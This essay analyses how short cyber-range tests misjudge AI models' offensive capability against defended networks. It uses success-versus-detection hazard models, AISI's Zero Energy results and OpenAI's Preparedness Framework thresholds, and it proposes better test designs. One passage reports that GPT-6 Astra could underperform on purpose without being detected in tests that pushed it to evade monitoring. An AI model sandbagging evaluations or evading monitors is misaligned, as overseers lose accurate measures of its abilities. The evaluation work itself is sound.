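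Other conditions help the attacker. A network without employees has nobody to report a strange message or ask why their account has stopped working. Having no employees also helps the defender by removing false alarms and complaints about downtime, so the overall effect depends on whether the test penalizes disruption. Weak monitoring gives an attacker more time, as happened when alias2-mini monitored the wrong part of the network. Badly secured monitoring can be worse than none, since at the company it gave the attacker a password that the defender had just changed.

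If alerts carry no penalty and nobody responds to them, an agent has no reason to avoid triggering them. An agent that fails 6,000 times before succeeding scores the same as one that succeeds on its first try. On a network with an active defender, the first agent would probably lose its access long before its last attempt.

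## What a short test against a defended network can show

An attempt on a defended network ends when the intruder succeeds or the defenders detect the intruder. If the test stops before then, the run is censored. A simple model shows how far a two-hour score can be from the outcome of a longer attack. Its rates are illustrative and do not describe any real AI model or company.

### Success and detection as competing events

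Let s be the hazard rate of success and d the hazard rate of detection, both per hour and both constant. Assume that detection ends the attempt at once. The chance that an attempt has ended within t hours is 1 − exp(−(s + d)t), and a share s/(s + d) of the endings are successes. This gives

chance of success within t hours = s/(s + d) × (1 − exp(−(s + d)t))

If s is 0.05, an unopposed intruder would need 20 hours on average, and if d is 0.2, the defenders would take five hours on average to notice. After two hours, 39 per cent of attempts have ended, and a fifth of those are successes, so the score in a two-hour test is about 8 per cent. Without a time limit, the intruder succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

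The next table keeps s at 0.05 and changes only the defenders.

| Average time to detect | Success within 2 hours | Success within 8 hours | Success with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defenders | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 100 hours | 9% | 32% | 83% |
| 5 hours | 8% | 17% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 2% | 2% |

At two hours, the first three rows are only two percentage points apart, a difference too small to detect with 100 attempts per row. With no time limit, they range from 20 to 100 per cent. A two-hour score can therefore show the effect of defenders who usually react within an hour or so, but hardly any of the effect of slower ones.

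Testers can learn more from a short test if they record how each attempt ended. With five-hour detection, about eight of 100 attempts succeed within two hours, the defenders detect 31, and the time limit cuts off the other 61. Eight successes out of 39 completed attempts is 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent the intruder would achieve without a limit. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 36 per cent, but it is much better than the raw score of 8 per cent.

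This shortcut works only if the rates stay constant. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took more than five hours, so a two-hour test would have put s at zero. The earlier formula for the detection race instead assumes that every intruder needs the same amount of time. If the intruder here always needed exactly 20 hours, the two-hour score would be zero and the chance of success with no time limit would be only 2 per cent.

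### From one attempt to a campaign

An evicted attacker may come back. If the attacker makes ten attempts with no time limit, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. An attempt lasts four hours on average, so ten take only about 40 hours inside the network. The model does not include the time the attacker needs to get back in.

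If the defenders fix something after each eviction and s halves every time, the chance of success falls from 20 per cent on the first attempt to 11 on the second, 6 on the third and 3 on the fourth. The chance of at least one success is about 33 per cent over the first three attempts and 37 per cent over ten. It would still be about 37 per cent over a hundred.

Doubling d after each eviction would have the same effect as halving s, because without a time limit only the ratio between them matters. The company can therefore get the same protection by removing weaknesses or by noticing intruders sooner. But attackers can also learn from each failure, and if that cancels out what the defenders learn, the total goes back up to 89 per cent.

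| Illustrative result | Assumption behind it | Result under a different assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 8% in a two-hour test | The limit cuts off 61% of attempts | 17% with an eight-hour limit |
| 20% in one attempt without a limit | Detection ends the attempt at once | 28% if the intruder can keep working for two more hours |
| 89% over ten attempts | Each attempt is an independent chance | 20% if the attacker always beats one company in five and never beats the others |
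| 37% over ten attempts | s halves after each eviction | 59% if s falls by a quarter each time |

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. A 20 per cent success rate could mean that the attacker has one chance in five at every company, or that one company in five has a weakness this attacker always finds in time. A test that attacks each network once can't distinguish the two. With ten attempts at each company, the success rate would rise to 89 per cent in the first case and stay at 20 per cent in the second. The results of GPT-5.5's repeated attempts on AgentCyberRange fell between these extremes.

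### Questions to ask of a test report

Readers can use the model to identify six things to look for in a report. The right-hand column shows how much each could matter in the example with five-hour detection.

| Question | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Could the attacker prepare? | If preparation triples s, success in one unlimited attempt rises from 20% to 43% |
| Which clock stopped the run? | Success is 8% after two hours, 17% after eight and 20% with no limit |
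| What ended the failed runs? | Of the 92 failures in 100 two-hour attempts, 31 were detections and 61 ran out of time |
| Could the attacker return? | Ten independent attempts raise success from 20% to 89% |
| Did the defenders learn? | If s halves after each eviction, 89% falls to 37% |
| How much attention did the defenders give the target? | If detection takes 50 hours instead of five, success in one unlimited attempt rises from 20% to 71% |

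The last question is easy to overlook when a test has an active defender. An AI defender with 30 machines to protect and nothing else to do may notice an intruder ten times sooner than a company's staff would. In that case, a reader who applied the test's result to the company would expect 20 per cent of attacks to succeed, when the right figure is 71 per cent.

Zero Energy had no active defender, so it measured how quickly the models could succeed, but not how quickly a defender would have stopped them.

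Because of that gap, a perfect score on the range is compatible with very different results against active defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Against defenders who detect intruders in five hours on average, it would have finished before being detected 5 per cent of the time if it always needed 15.4 hours, or 18 per cent if it succeeded at a constant rate with the same median. Against defenders who take 20 days on average, it would have done so at least 95 per cent of the time on either assumption.

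### When a low score is a lower bound

If the same agent continues on the same network under the same rules, extra time can only add successes. Apart from sampling error, its score after two hours is a lower bound on its score after 20 hours. This bound doesn't apply to a real company, where the attacker and the defenders may both behave differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its test results a lower bound on what the model can do, because longer runs, different software or further training could reveal more. AISI took the same view of Zero Energy, writing that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

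Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sounded more cautious about the same test. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. His statement and AISI's can both be true, because AISI was describing the models' abilities, while Haigh was describing what would happen at an organisation with people watching for attacks.

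A test score can underestimate how well a real attack would go. The test may reach a limit while the agent is still making progress. The attacker may have had no time to prepare, no second attempt and no expert to help when the agent got stuck. AISI said that human steering, better software around the agent or a larger budget could each have improved the Zero Energy results. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected, though mainly in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

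Other conditions make a score too high. If alerts have no consequences, an agent keeps access that it would otherwise lose. The setup mistake made Zero Energy easier. According to Help Net Security, AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked recent patches. The models also only had to obtain one administrator's credential, while a criminal who wanted to steal data or halt production would have had more to do.

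Some differences between the simulated network and real ones could raise or lower the score. Zero Energy had no employees to report an intruder or be deceived by one, and no old, forgotten equipment, which is often easier to attack. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

A test with both kinds of flaw gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the example, a two-hour test without defenders records 10 per cent. That is half the true figure for one unlimited attempt on a company that takes five hours on average to detect intruders, but four times the figure for a company that takes half an hour.

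### Test designs that would answer more

Testers can begin by letting some runs continue until the agent succeeds, loses its access or gives up. For each run, they should publish when the first alert came, when a defender acted, when the agent succeeded and why the run ended. These records would also show whether s and d stay constant, which a single score cannot show.

A test is more informative when the penalty for raising alerts is that the agent loses access instead of points. A program can imitate a busy security team by placing each alert in a queue and cutting the agent off after a delay drawn from a real company's records. Some alerts would never reach the front of the queue. This takes few resources and lets testers run the same attack against a fast team and a slow one. The software that raises the alerts also has to be realistic.

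Realistic staffing also means giving defenders other work. They should receive false alarms and look after machines that nobody is attacking, and they should not know when the attack will start. In a month-long test, the attack could begin on a random day. Testers could then count the hours each side spent on the target, which would measure the time asymmetry directly.

Few testers let attackers return after an eviction. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring method that could help, although it was designed for agents that search for flaws. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security company. The method treats repeated runs on one target as a single campaign and counts each distinct flaw once. An agent that finds the same three flaws in all ten runs scores three, while one that finds a different flaw in each run scores ten.

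Conde and colleagues also suggest running the agent with and without a memory of earlier attempts, and patching flaws between runs. These variations could separate the two kinds of learning in the campaign model. Suppose testers ran ten attempts in each of three settings:

| Setting | Attacker remembers earlier attempts | Defenders make fixes between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
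| C | Yes | Yes |

Comparing A with B would show what the attacker learns, and comparing B with C would show how much the defenders' fixes help. The method doesn't include defenders who evict the agent, so testers would have to add them and record when they acted.

### What longer tests cost and what short tests do well

A realistic range takes a long time to build. The Jakarta Post reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. A range with staff, false alarms and ordinary office activity would probably take longer, and newer models might solve it just as quickly.

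People would also cost more than the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, so running it continuously for a month would cost about $8,000. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock for the same month would cost $43,000, at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a professional. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points could take nearly 100 of these month-long campaigns, or about $5 million. Few testers could pay that for every new model, so most defended tests will have to use automated defenders, with people in a small number of runs to check that the automated defenders behave like a real team.

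Testers can save some money by not repeating runs that add no new information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough or no longer changing. The tool cut the number of planned runs by between 57 and 97 per cent without affecting the estimated scores. A tester who saved 57 per cent and spent the money on longer runs could make each remaining run 2.3 times as long.

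AISI got those savings on public benchmarks such as mathematics and writing, where a tester may plan thousands of runs. When a cyber range test has only ten attempts, few can be cut. Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the test was meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent.

Short standard tests are still useful for comparing models before a release and for detecting changes in how fast models attack. If s doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 in the example, the two-hour score rises from 8 to 15 per cent, and testers can do enough two-hour runs to measure that rise. A success within two hours also shows that the model can beat that network under those conditions.

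However, a short test can rank models in the wrong order when one is fast and another is quiet. Suppose a fast, noisy model has an s of 0.1 and a d of 0.8, and a slow, quiet model has 0.03 for both. Within two hours, the fast model has a 9 per cent chance of success and the slow one 6 per cent. With no time limit, the fast model's chance rises to only 11 per cent and the slow one's to 50 per cent, so an espionage service would choose the slow one.

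A sensible compromise would be to give every model the short test and run long campaigns against a defended network with only the most capable ones. If both used the same network, testers could learn how well a model's score on the short test predicts its result in a long campaign. They would have to recheck this as models change, because a new model may be harder to detect than older ones without being faster.

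### Attacker time in AISI's caveats and OpenAI's thresholds

In April 2026, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure from its tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI made a similar point in May, saying its evidence did not show how AI would perform against defended company networks.

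AISI publishes how many tokens the models used and, for Zero Energy, how many hours. None of these caveats gives a figure for how long a real attacker could keep trying. AISI comes closest in its April report, where it says that real attacks take human experts many hours, days or weeks, and that it expects scores to keep rising beyond the 100-million-token limit.

OpenAI's thresholds have consequences for what the company may build and release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

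- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Neither level specifies how long the attacker has, how much computation the attacker can buy or whether anyone is defending the target. The framework's table of thresholds also doesn't define "hardened". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains the High level in terms of "well-defended systems" and "stealthy" intrusions, which suggests that detection matters, but it doesn't give a detection time.

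OpenAI does specify time elsewhere in the same table. A model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. The company also recognises that time matters in cyber attacks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the growing risk to models' ability to work alone for longer.

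In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's summary of the model's abilities closely follows the first condition, on finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The expert-led tests behind the decision used real software in a laboratory, not a company network with staff on watch. The word "hardened" referred to protections built into a browser and an operating system.

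A 24-hour limit would have affected those tests too. The model would have succeeded on the operating system but failed on the browser. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to break into the official release. The model could use up to 64 sub-agents at once, so the 41 hours on the browser may have included as many as 2,600 agent-hours, more than a person works in a year.

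Leaving out attacker time makes the threshold cautious in one way, because a model that can meet a condition has crossed the threshold however long it takes. But a short test can then show only that a model has reached the threshold, not that it hasn't. A developer who reports that a model failed within ten hours hasn't ruled out success with more time, and the threshold sets no minimum length for a test.

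The wording may soon change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. A more specific condition could be that a model can take over a network like Marlow Freight's, where six staff look after 4,000 computers, within 30 days if it is allowed to return after being evicted. Testers could check that, though a developer might then treat a model that needs 31 days as safe. The condition would also have to limit computation, because 64 agents can do far more in 30 days than one.
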